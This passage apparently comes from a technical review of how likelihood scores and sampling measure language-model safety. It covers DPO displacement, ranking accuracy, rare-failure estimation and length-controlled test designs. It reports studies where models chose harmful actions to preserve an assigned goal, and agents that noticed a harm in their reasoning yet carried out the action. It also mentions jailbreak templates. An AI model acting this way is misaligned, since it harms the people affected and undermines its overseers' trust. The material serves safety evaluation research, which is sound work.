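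The penalty depends on a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. For DPO, $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. Under the narrower objective, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, perfect training would reduce the probability of every response in the data to at most 37% of its original value. Pipano and colleagues call a loss displacement-resistant if $f$ is lowest at some $t \geq 1$. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

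Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. It works like DPO with β divided by $t$, so halving a response's probability doubles its β. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's.

| Win rate against the original model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
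| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Preferred responses still lost likelihood under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Among those that lost likelihood in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO kept the model from getting worse with long training, but hardly improved its summaries. These tests did not cover safety.

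*Suan* (2026) tested safety tuning and found that DPO and SafeDPO, a version of DPO for safety, sharply lowered the likelihood of preferred responses in Gemma-2. Its own method, also called Suan, limits drift from the reference model and had the best balance of safety, over-refusal and helpfulness among the methods compared. The paper also warns that the attack success rate is a poor measure of safety when a model's quality collapses, as happened with DPO at β = 0.01. A model that writes nonsense gives few usable harmful answers, so its outputs need a quality check as well.

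### Ranking accuracy can rise while answers get worse

Preference training often fails to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of four public models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general chat preferences, and calculated the accuracy each model would have reached if its training had worked perfectly.

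| Ranking accuracy | Raw | Raw, ideal | Per token | Per token, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The ideal figures are medians over a range of values of β. Preferred responses are usually longer, which helps explain why raw accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing. Dividing by length raises accuracy by 11 to 14 points but leaves all four models only slightly better than chance. Chen and colleagues doubt that the length-normalized accuracy means much in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

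One reason for the low accuracy is that DPO starts from the reference model's ranking. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, perfect training would give a raw margin of

$$M^* = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With β = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 0.7, the margin grows by 8.5 nats. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-likelihood by 1 nat, $M_{\text{ref}}$ is about −100, so even a perfectly trained model would rank the pair wrongly.

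Actual training stops well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO corrects a wrong ranking only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(-\beta M_{\text{ref}})$ or below. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a pair that starts 10 nats behind and to 0.00005 for one that starts 100 nats behind. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins that were already positive.

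The researchers then compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which depends on what the model itself writes. They used GPT-4 to judge 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at different stages of DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, as the model moved further from its reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on held-out data was still falling then, so a developer watching only loss and ranking accuracy would have seen no reason to stop. Ranking accuracy and win rate also tended to agree when a modified loss gave the reference model more influence. These results concern general answer quality in one fairly small model, and the two measures could diverge at a different point for safety.

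### Is win rate the only sound evaluation?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation one can justify from preference data alone. They require a score to meet two conditions. If there is only one prompt, one response from the model and one from a rival, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. And when prompts or responses vary, the score must weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that only one family of scores meets both conditions:

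$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}\big[h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the rival model and $h$ is any increasing function. With $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy on fixed pairs fails the weighting condition because the model may almost never write either response. DPO's loss has the same flaw, so it can improve while the model writes worse responses that are not in the data, as in outcome B of the three-response example.

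The proof is sound, but its conditions don't always suit safety evaluation. Weighting by frequency takes only averages into account. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any harmful request harmfully on each attempt, while a second always answers 0.1% of the requests harmfully and never the rest. Their average harm rates are equal. But an attacker who tries each request 5,000 times would have a 99% chance of getting a harmful answer to any given request from the first model, while the second would still refuse 99.9% of the requests. An evaluator who cares about persistent attackers therefore needs a score other than the average.

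People's preferences also don't measure safety alone. Suppose 95% of test prompts are harmless and 5% are harmful, and a new model wins 60% of comparisons on the harmless ones but none on the harmful ones. Its overall win rate is 57%, so it looks better than its rival although it is less safe. Real preferences can also differ from safety ratings. In Elhassan and colleagues' medical comparisons, 19.8% of clinicians' votes went to an answer that the same clinician had rated no safer on any of the safety criteria.

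The conflict disappears if judges consider only which response is safer. Suppose a safe response always beats a harmful one and ties count as half. If the model answers harmfully with probability $p$ and its rival with probability $q$, independently of each other, the win rate on a single request is

$$(1-p)q + \tfrac12\big[(1-p)(1-q) + pq\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(q-p).$$

Against a fixed rival, this win rate gives the same information as the attack success rate, so a safety evaluator can just measure how often the model's own responses are harmful.

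Training directly for win rate is harder than measuring it. Zhang and Ranganath tried this with Pythia 2.8B and got win rates between 34% and 70% against the starting model, depending on the settings. Replacing the learned reward model with the same judge that scored the final responses did not reliably help. The best predictor of success was how well the optimization had gone. This suggests that developers may still need to train on easier objectives such as DPO and use win rate or harm rate to choose a checkpoint.

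## How well do probability scores predict what a model does when sampled?

Probability scores predict sampled behaviour fairly well when they add up many possible responses or compare single-token answers to a question the model has just read. They do worse when they compare fixed texts that the model would rarely write itself. Few of the studies that measured both probabilities and samples involved refusals, so some of the evidence comes from exam questions and pronouns.

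### Adding up short continuations

The test closest to safety scoring is the one by Kapoor and colleagues. Their program builds a tree of possible responses to a prompt. At each step it keeps the most likely next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two tokens. It stops after eight tokens, so the tree has at most $2^8 = 256$ branches. A judge model labels each branch, and the score is the total probability of the harmful ones:

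$$H(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{tree},\; J(x,y)=1} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Every branch has the same number of tokens, so no continuation loses probability by being longer. Eight tokens are usually enough to show whether the model has begun to comply. The sum over branches is also closer to the probability of a whole class of responses than any single string's probability could be.

Scores at equal depth still favor predictable text. Suppose model S nearly always refuses and model C nearly always complies. In S, the refusing opening has more than 99% of the probability, so the tree contains no complying branch and the score is 0. In C, the tree keeps only the complying opening, but each later token is a choice among about 2.7 equally likely ones. Keeping two of them retains about 74% of the probability at each step and only 12% after seven steps. The score ranks the models correctly but puts C at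 0.12 when its true compliance rate is above 99.9%. Real text can lose much less probability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.91 when the highest score among 18 jailbreak templates was used.

To check the scores against behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 harmful requests with the 18 templates, which are fixed wordings meant to make a model comply. They sampled 100 responses to each of the 540 resulting prompts and had a different model judge them.

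| Model | Rank correlation of score and harm rate | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Prompts with higher scores led to more harmful responses even in a regression that controlled for the request and the template. Some requests and templates produce more harm than others, which could account for part of the correlation. Llama's rank correlation was low and its linear correlation was high, possibly because many of its prompts had scores and harm rates near zero, where the order is mostly noise.

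These correlations compare prompts within one model. They don't show that a score of 0.2 means a 20% harm rate, or that the score ranks different models correctly. With the templates, Mistral's highest scores came to 0.78, below the 0.91 of both Qwen models, but all three models gave a harmful response to every request under at least one template. That measure of sampled harm was at its maximum for all three, so it couldn't confirm the difference in scores.

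### Choosing between two letters

A much closer match comes from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026). The paper tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms, where the model could preserve its goal only by causing the harm. The prompt described both options, labelled them A and B, and asked for one letter. The score $d$ is the logit of the harmful option's letter minus the logit of the other letter.

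Several things made the options comparable. Each answer was a single token, so its probability could not depend on length or on how a longer answer was worded. The researchers swapped the letters between versions of a prompt so that a general preference for "A" would cancel out. They considered only the two letters, so no probability went to other ways of giving the same answer.

After the model had chosen a letter, the researchers asked it to act by calling one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined. They sampled 30 such responses per conflict. In further runs they inserted each letter themselves, to see what followed a choice the model would rarely make. It took the harmful action about 98.1% of the time after the harmful letter and 3.4% after the other one. The overall probability of a harmful action is therefore approximately

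$$P(\text{harmful action}) \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,\sigma(d/\tau),$$

where $\tau = 0.7$ is the sampling temperature. With $d = -1$, the model chooses the harmful letter 19% of the time and acts harmfully 22% of the time. Letting the two constants vary from conflict to conflict barely improved the predictions.

The test was easy in two ways. In 197 of the 252 conflicts, the model chose the harmful option almost never or almost always, which left little room for error. The letter also remained in the conversation when the model acted, so the result mainly shows that this model's actions match the answer it has just given.

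Probability scores matched the model's sampled choices less closely when the setting changed. The researchers placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios and measured the model's choices in several formats.

| Format, with the same 94 conflicts | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Choice between two letters (from probabilities) | 37.5% |
| One sentence saying what it would do next | 47.8% |
| One tool call | 73.8% |
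| Simulated mailbox, harmful action spelled out | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful action left to infer | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, facts must be found first | 2.8% |

The harm rates for the sentence and the tool call come from ten samples per conflict, and the mailbox figures come from twenty. Moving from a sentence to a tool call raised the harm rate by 26 points with the same facts, so a letter score could not have predicted both rates. The fictional context alone lowered the logit difference by about 7.5 but largely preserved the order of the conflicts, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A score can therefore still help rank situations by risk when it no longer indicates the level of risk.

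In 84% of the runs behind the 2.8% in the last row, the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it, so the low figure doesn't mean that it usually refused. When it did one or the other, it chose harm about one time in six. A margin between two fixed options doesn't account for this third outcome. The same is true of a margin between a refusal and a harmful answer, because a model may write something that is neither.

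### Likelihoods against written answers

Probability scores often match a model's written answers poorly on multiple-choice exams, even though the prompt lists all the options. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared three ways of finding a model's answer. One takes the option letter with the highest probability, another takes the option whose whole text has the highest likelihood, and the third takes the option the model picks when it writes a response. The paper tested ten models on MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Belebele (reading comprehension).

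| Share of questions with the same answer as the written response | Option letter | Whole option |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mean of ten models | 59% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, mean of ten models | 57% | 32% |
| Belebele, mean of ten models | 74% | 60% |
| LLaMA-2-7B on TruthfulQA | 26.4% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA | 82.9% | 26.4% |

Scores for option letters agreed with the written responses more often than scores for whole options did in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and test. Length may be one reason, since whole options often differ in length and letters don't. But whole options also differ in wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Three of the four exceptions were on MMLU, including those for both Mistral models, so scoring a short answer doesn't guarantee better agreement.

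Letter choices agreed with written responses more often in the chat version of LLaMA-2 than in the base version, at all three sizes and on all three tests. This is mildly encouraging for safety scores, which researchers mostly compute for chat models. But when the score used whole options, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B agreed with its written answers on only 26.4% of TruthfulQA questions, and a typical safety margin also compares whole texts.

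Methods that disagree in this way can still produce similar averages. Vicuna-7B answered 22.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in writing and 20.1% by option letter, but the two methods picked the same option only half the time. Two safety measures could likewise give the same overall rate while flagging different prompts.

A stable score can also be inaccurate. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,800 MMLU questions while the prompt assigned it different identities, such as "a migrant". Accuracy varied less between identities when the researchers scored option letters by mean log-likelihood (average standard deviation 0.013) than when the model generated its answers (0.020). The probability score is less noisy, but it could be consistently measuring something slightly different from what the model does when it generates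 an answer.

### Nearly equal texts can still disagree

If length were the only problem, probability scores should be reliable for two texts that differ in a single word. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar case, misgendering, which here mainly means using the wrong pronoun for a person whose pronouns the text has already made clear. The probability test puts "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe" into the same sentence, each in the right grammatical form, and picks the version with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a pronoun that the tokenizer splits into several pieces isn't penalized for its length.

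For the sampling test, six models each wrote five 50-token continuations of each context, and a program checked the first pronoun in each continuation. In 20.2% of cases, the two tests disagreed about whether the model had misgendered the person. The rate was 24.2% when the correct pronoun was "xe".

Agreement of about 80% can arise by chance. If two tests each find errors in a random 10% of cases, they will agree 82% of the time. The researchers therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no measures are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

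| Dataset | Source of the test sentences | Correlation across models and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | Written in advance | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | Written in advance | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | Generated by the tested model | 0.40 to 0.76 |

For the two datasets with prewritten sentences, these figures come from continuations that began just before the missing pronoun. Adding the correct pronoun and the rest of the sentence to the context hardly changed the pattern.

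Subramonian and colleagues derive why the tests disagree. Let $a$ be the text before the pronoun and $b$ the fixed text after it. Treating each pronoun as one token, the probability test chooses

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \pi(p \mid a)\,\pi(b \mid a, p).$$

Sampling depends only on $\pi(p \mid a)$, because the model has not yet written anything after the pronoun. If the next token is a pronoun, the chance that the sampled pronoun differs from $p^*$ is

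$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\pi(p^* \mid a)}{\sum_p \pi(p \mid a)}.$$

Suppose that, among the pronouns, the model gives "they" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.3, and that the rest of the sentence is three times as likely after "she". The test picks "she", because the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, but a sampled pronoun will be something else 70% of the time. If the rest of the sentence were equally likely after either pronoun, the test would pick "they", and a sampled pronoun would differ from that 40% of the time. This is the lowest possible rate here, because the test gives a single answer while sampling sometimes produces less likely ones.

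The raw margin of C has the same problem, because the later tokens of the two fixed responses outweigh the opening. When C generates its own response, it samples the opening before any of those later tokens exist.

The derivation helps explain why agreement was best on TANGO, where the researchers built the test sentences from text the model had generated. The words after the pronoun were therefore ones the model might well write. But part of this agreement is built into the method, because the words a model writes after a pronoun tend to fit that pronoun best.

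The sampling test is sometimes wrong too. It counts a continuation with no pronoun as correct, misses errors after the first pronoun, and doesn't detect when a pronoun refers to somebody else. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that models often repeated a name instead of using a pronoun, and sometimes added gendered words such as "girl" with no basis in the text. So when a probability disagrees with a judged sample, the sample may have been misjudged.

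### Temperature and greedy decoding

A log-likelihood normally describes a model at temperature 1, where it samples from its probabilities unchanged. Developers often use lower temperatures, which favour the likelier tokens. At temperature $\tau$, a token's probability becomes proportional to its original probability raised to the power $1/\tau$. Greedy decoding is the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. In S, the harmful opening has a probability of one in 8,100 at temperature 1 and about one in 380,000 at 0.7.

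The effect can go in either direction, depending on how the model divides its probability. In both rows of this invented example, a model refuses 40% of the time, always with the same opening, and complies 60% of the time.

| Compliance rate | τ = 1 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complying opening with 60% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| Six complying openings with 10% each | 60% | 45% | 27% | 0% |

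In the second row, the refusal is the most likely single opening, although the model usually complies. Greedy decoding is therefore biased towards the class with fewer wordings, as is a score based on one string. A raw margin and a greedy test might both make a model look safe because they favour the stock refusal.

Greedy decoding can also hide differences between models. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding, and Phi-4 looked only slightly safer. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, Qwen to 63.9%, and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

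Other sampling settings matter in a similar way. Subramonian and colleagues used top-50 filtering, which allows only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. An opening with a probability of 1% may never appear under such settings, although a likelihood score still counts it. Part of the close match in Jaipersaud and Creager comes from dividing the logit difference by their sampling temperature. That correction works for a choice between two tokens, but in longer responses the temperature changes the token probabilities at every step, so no single division of the margin gives the right answer.

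*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies greedy decoding, where a given prompt either produces the target token or doesn't. Its probabilities are over randomly drawn prompts, so they would not match the harm rate from asking the same question many times.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Whole-response likelihoods can predict sampled behaviour very well if they serve as weights. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from a modified model that is more likely to behave badly and then corrects for the modification. They weaken the model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activations. If $q$ is the modified model, $\pi$ the original and $J(x, y_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response, the estimated harm rate from $k$ responses is

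$$\hat P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, J(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q.$$

If the modified model $q$ writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000 when harmful responses are counted. The logarithm of this weight is the same kind of log-ratio as DPO's implicit reward. Small differences between the models' token probabilities still add up over a long response, but here they don't bias the average, because each weight corrects for how often $q$ produces that exact text.

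Later tokens add noise to the weights. A drift of 0.06 nats per token over 299 tokens changes a weight by a factor of about 60 million. One remedy Angell and colleagues use is to let the modified model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability in the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so they cancel exactly, however long the response is.

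With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally matched the harm rates from 10,000 ordinary samples, across five models and 313 requests. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful responses in the 10,000 samples. Even the larger sample is imprecise for rare failures, since ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a reworded version. The researchers had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with paraphrasing. Ordinary sampling supported the estimates. In a test on 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and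 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimated rates.

Another approach from 2026 extrapolates from models that comply often to one that rarely does. It mixes the logits of the original model with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{modified}}.$$

The mixture is the modified model at $\alpha = 0$ and the original at $\alpha = 1$. It writes a response token by token, and a judge decides whether the response complies. Researchers measure the compliance rate at several values of $\alpha$, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rates below 50%, and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$. If the rate were 10% at 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line would predict 0.001% for the original model. This method doesn't score a fixed response, so length doesn't enter the estimate directly.

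The test used Qwen3-4B and harmful prompts with which it had not complied in 100 attempts. The extrapolation had to separate prompts that produced compliance within 100,000 attempts from those that did not. It matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat a simple version of importance sampling that lacked the refinements of Angell and colleagues. However, separating the two groups is easier than estimating each rate correctly, and the line may not stay straight. The trend will also miss the original model's rare failures if they take a form that the modified model almost never produces.

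Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts instead. They measure how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to produce a harmful output, transform the probabilities as $-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a line to the ten highest values to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. The predictions were off by an average factor of about 50 when they used the probability of one fixed sentence, and about 1.5 when they used the share of sampled outputs containing a key term. The sampled probabilities were much larger and therefore easier to predict on this scale, so the two errors aren't directly comparable. Both tests also compare each measure only with itself at a larger scale, so they don't show whether the fixed sentence's probability predicts the sampled outputs.

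### What goes with agreement

| What the score uses | Length of the compared texts | Agreement with samples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful branches of a tree (Kapoor and colleagues) | Eight tokens each | Rank correlation of 0.53–0.73 within a model |
| One of two letters (Jaipersaud and Creager) | One token each | Nearly exact for the action that follows, weaker in other formats |
| One option letter (Lyu and colleagues) | One token each | 57–74% of questions, by dataset |
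| Whole options (Lyu and colleagues) | Unequal | 32–60% of questions, by dataset |
| One sentence with different pronouns (Subramonian and colleagues) | Nearly equal, averaged per token | 79.8% of cases, but correlations from about 0 to 0.76 |
| Weighted responses (Angell and colleagues) | Any length, with both models scoring the same text | Close, except for the rarest failures |

The scores that predict better use text close to what the model would generate. The tree and the weighted samples both consist of likely continuations from the model itself or a closely related model, and both cover many wordings. The letter choice works when the action directly follows it. Scores based on sentences written in advance do worse even when the sentences are almost equal in length, so equal length is not enough to make a score predictive.

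None of these studies isolates length, which would require changing the length of a scored response while keeping its meaning, its style and the model the same, and then checking each version against samples. The comparison between option letters and whole options comes closest, but it also changes the wording. Kapoor and colleagues report correlations only for trees of a single depth. None of the studies compares the usual raw margin, between a short refusal and a long harmful answer, with refusal rates across a set of models. The clearest evidence on margins and refusals together is still the DPO experiment in which training on preference margins made models refuse less, but displaced probability caused that change, rather than length.

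## How can a likelihood test be designed so that length does not decide it?

An evaluator can keep length from deciding a likelihood test by choosing the scored texts carefully or by adjusting the results afterwards. Careful selection is usually safer, because adjustment relies on an assumption about how length affects the score.

### Answers of equal length

The most direct method is to give every candidate answer the same number of tokens. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) did this in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, which studies whether models can detect quantization, the storage of a model's weights at lower precision. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognize whether a text came from its 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version. They compared the summed log-likelihoods of short answers such as "16-bit", which all had the same format and token length. They did not use first-token probabilities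 because these often differ from what a model generates.

Their tests had two or three options, so they also corrected accuracy for guessing. If $q$ is the accuracy expected by chance, the corrected accuracy is $(\mathrm{Acc} - q)/(1 - q)$. After training, the model's accuracy was about 61% with two options and 60% with three, which gives corrected values of 0.22 and 0.40.

Texts of equal length can still differ in predictability. For example, model S nearly always refuses and model C nearly always complies. After the opening, each token of the stock refusal is 0.7 nats easier to predict than a token of the harmful answer.

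| Raw margin in nats (invented) | Model S | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses 10 tokens | 15.3 | −0.7 |
| Both responses 12 tokens | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Both responses 300 tokens | 218.3 | 202.3 |

The texts should be short as well as equal in length, because C correctly looks unsafe at 10 tokens but not at 12. A short test, however, leaves out most of a real answer and can miss a response that begins with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions. Evaluators also need to recount the tokens with each model's tokenizer.

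### Two labels instead of two responses

Another option is to ask the model for a verdict and compare two short labels. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, used this method to audit six safety benchmarks for models that take both images and text. Each model saw a photograph and a user's request, with an instruction to answer SAFE or UNSAFE. The score is

$$s(x) = \log\frac{\pi(\text{UNSAFE} \mid x)}{\pi(\text{SAFE} \mid x)}.$$

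A positive score means the model leans towards UNSAFE. The labels may have different numbers of tokens, but this matters little if the first token of a label makes the rest nearly certain.

For the two models that ranked scenes best on one benchmark, the sign of the score matched the label they generated in 97–99% of cases. Replacing the labels with YES and NO hardly changed how well the scores separated safe from unsafe scenes. Rewording the instruction had a larger effect. Across four versions, a better threshold could have raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy by 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the wording.

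A score of zero is a doubtful boundary between safe and unsafe. Across 600 pairs of scenes, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. In one pair, about camera settings for photographing trains, the model's probability of UNSAFE, relative to SAFE, rose from 8.5% for a view from above a rail yard to 26.9% for a photographer standing on the track. Both probabilities were below 50%, so the model labelled both scenes safe even though it ranked them correctly.

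### Judging a situation unsafe and acting safely

A label score measures a model's judgement, which can differ from what the model does. Barrios and Barrios also gave two small models the requests from 150 pairs without a safety instruction, and had three other models check the answers for warnings. Qwen3.5-2B warned of a risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in about a quarter of each. Yet both models' label scores ranked at least 92% of the same pairs correctly. The prompts differed, so part of this gap may come from the safety instruction.

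*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents that operate a computer. Its 600 tasks look harmless until the agent combines facts from different screens. For example, one screen shows that a hot tub runs at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Agents recognized the harm when asked about the same screens, but when they carried out the tasks, open-weight models and several flagship models caused the harm in 71–92% of runs without reasoning and 18–52% with it. One DeepSeek model wrote out the conflict in its reasoning in 81–87% of its harmful runs but still confirmed the action.

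The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though some left many harmless tasks unfinished. The gap between judgement and behaviour can also depend on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that open-weight models recognized a harm but still gave guidance on it at a rate of 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance, so no single correction would turn judgements into predictions of behaviour.

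Asking the model which action it would take, as Jaipersaud and Creager did with lettered options, comes closer to measuring behaviour, but the result may not carry over to other formats.

### Crossing length with safety

To test full responses, an evaluator can write four responses to each request: short safe, long safe, short unsafe and long unsafe. Each pair of a safe and an unsafe response gives a margin. Suppose the short responses have 12 tokens and the long ones 300, the openings of S and C are as before, and every later token has a log-probability of −1 nat.

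| Raw margin in nats (invented) | Model S | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Short safe, long unsafe | 297 | 281 |
| Short safe, short unsafe | 9 | −7 |
| Long safe, long unsafe | 9 | −7 |
| Long safe, short unsafe | −279 | −295 |
| **Average** | **9** | **−7** |

The average has the right sign for both models because each length appears equally often on both sides. The effect of length is half the difference between the first and last rows, or 288 nats for both models. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how much each token lowers the log-likelihood.

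The average removes the effect of length only if extra tokens lower the log-likelihood equally in safe and unsafe text. If the long safe response were 0.1 nats per token easier to predict than the long unsafe one, the long pair's margin would rise by about 30 nats and the average by about 15. C's average would then be about +8, and C would look safe. Evaluators should therefore report all four margins. A large difference between the two equal-length margins suggests that wording, or some other difference between the texts, affects the score.

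This design takes more work because somebody has to write four responses and check that the two safe ones are equally safe and the two unsafe ones equally harmful. Changing length without changing content is hard. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of model outputs, had annotators judge pairs of outputs again after rewriting them to reverse which was longer. It warns that this does not separate length bias from quality, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may also change quality. Similarly, a long harmful answer may contain instructions that a short one leaves out.

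### What RM-Bench found

The reward-model benchmark *RM-Bench* applies a similar design to 441 safety prompts. Of these, 284 call for a refusal, and 157 are acceptable questions that sound alarming. Each response comes in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The preferred responses average 25, 172 and 385 tokens in these three versions, and the rejected ones average 29, 183 and 438.

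Pairing every preferred version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the benchmark, a comparison counts as easy if the preferred response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the rejected response is more elaborate.

| Accuracy (%) | Harmful requests, easy | Harmful requests, normal | Harmful requests, hard | Acceptable questions, normal |
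|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 93.4 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, DPO on Nectar data | 97.1 | 84.5 | 39.4 | 90.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, DPO | 46.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, DPO on HH-RLHF data | 89.9 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 58.6 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, DPO on Chatbot Arena data | 63.7 | 29.8 | 10.1 | 94.3 |

The Nectar and SOLAR models have similar average accuracy on harmful requests, 73.7% and 76.9%, but the Nectar model favours elaborate responses and SOLAR favours concise ones. A test in which every refusal was shorter than the harmful answer would make SOLAR look much safer than the Nectar model, although they differ by only about 4 points when the refusal and the harmful answer match in style.

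The last column helps to detect a general preference for refusing or answering, which would not be clear from harmful requests alone. With matched styles, the HH-RLHF model chose the refusal for 95.7% of harmful requests but the helpful answer for only 58.6% of acceptable questions. The Chatbot Arena model showed the opposite pattern.

The benchmark would need more care with raw log-likelihoods. When both responses use Markdown, the rejected safety responses are still 53 tokens longer on average, which would add 53 nats to the margin at 1 nat per token. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a score could also depend on which of the two models' text the scored model predicts better. Comparing the concise and plain detailed versions isolates length best, since Markdown adds both length and formatting.

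Attempts to remove this bias can also remove a legitimate difference in length. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training pairs of a reward model so that it relied less on style. Its overall accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, but on acceptable questions, its accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

They traced much of this drop to 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs. In these pairs, the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred answer had more than twice as many words. The method had reduced their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the preference in 27% of them. Restoring their normal weight cut the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points. A full answer to a harmless question is usually longer than a refusal, so the method had partly taught the model to undervalue useful answers.

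### The same pair at different checkpoints

An evaluator can follow one model through training by scoring the same two responses at each checkpoint and comparing the margins. This takes little work, but like comparison with a reference model, it measures change rather than the level of safety, and it does not remove drift.

A control pair can help detect drift. Alongside the refusal and the harmful answer, the evaluator scores two harmless texts of the same lengths, 12 and 300 tokens, after a harmless prompt. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning makes every later token 0.06 nats less likely, both margins grow by 17.28 nats, so subtracting one change from the other correctly gives zero. If training changes harmful and harmless text by different amounts per token, however, the control removes only part of the drift, so it also helps to plot the log-probabilities of the openings and the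 tails separately.

### Regression on length

Regression is useful when the responses already exist and an evaluator can't rewrite them. If $T_{u,i}$ and $T_{s,i}$ are the token counts of the unsafe and safe responses in pair $i$, one can fit

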